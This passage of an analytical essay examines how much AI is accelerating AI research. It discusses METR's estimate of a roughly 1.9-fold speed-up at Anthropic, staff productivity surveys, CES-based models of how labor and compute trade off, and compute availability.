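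An agent that leaves most of its budget unspent isn't short of compute for thinking. Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to poor judgment about what would answer the question and when to start over. When they repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, nearly all the same problems appeared. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that bias alone is unlikely to explain them.

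Poor judgment can also increase the need for compute. Kirgis and colleagues note that agents have beaten a human baseline in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The agents did this by searching through many training configurations that a computer could score. This works when an experiment takes minutes. If each experiment took a week on 10,000 chips, a lab would want researchers who could rule out most configurations without testing them.

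### The speed-up at Anthropic

At Anthropic, people mostly supply the judgment while AI does much of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence of the effect. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training compute and staffing, and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees.

They measured the 1.9-fold acceleration (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but thought other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index could exaggerate the real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually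 slow.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks were treated, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4-fold. Anthropic's earlier estimate, which excluded the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7-fold. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that he agreed with many of the conclusions and that publishing what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster too.

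Staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers very little weight, partly because they came from informal polls on Slack. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up a whole company by the same factor.

A July note by Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) shows why, by applying the CES formula to coding and other research work. Anthropic's staff were producing eight times as much code as before. If code and other work are strong complements, with σ below about 0.5, then coding must have become at least 23 times faster, because researchers would have moved much of the time they saved to tasks that AI helped with less. If extra code is more valuable than strong complementarity implies, a smaller gain in coding speed could explain the same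 output. Kwa concluded that coding agents plausibly made the average researcher more than twice as productive.

METR's result barely constrains ρ for labor and compute. Suppose AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast and compute still contributes 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Better methods, which used to add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, must then be arriving about 2.7 times as fast. With α at 0.5, a 12-fold increase in research labor would imply a ρ of about −0.3 and a ceiling of about eight times the old pace. A sevenfold increase would put ρ close to zero, with no ceiling. A fourfold increase, the median guess in an earlier Anthropic poll, would mean labor replaces compute even more easily. Estimates of how much AI adds to research labor are far too rough to show which case is right.

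The trade-offs in OpenAI's survey suggest a smaller effect. If a team with agents and 30% less compute would be as productive as the same team with all its compute and no agents, then at an α of 0.59 the agents raise its output by only about 23%. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may be reluctant to give up their chips. But people who thought agents made their whole team several times as productive should have been willing to give up much more compute.

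Compute doesn't seem to have held Anthropic back so far. METR's researchers saw no significant bottleneck ahead, though thezvi quotes them admitting that their view changed several times during the investigation. But Anthropic's stock of chips wasn't fixed. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was nearly four times that of a year earlier. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that doesn't show what would have happened if the growth had stopped.

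Anthropic may also have had unusually plentiful compute for its experiments. Most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. At 30% of their rated speed, the roughly 700,000 H100e it had for research at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 FLOP in about three days with 8-bit arithmetic, or just under six with 16-bit. It could therefore run many experiments close to the size of its final training runs, the kind that Whitfill and Wu's second version treats as the scarce input. That advantage would shrink if Anthropic trained much larger models, or if a large AI workforce proposed far more experiments than its human researchers do.
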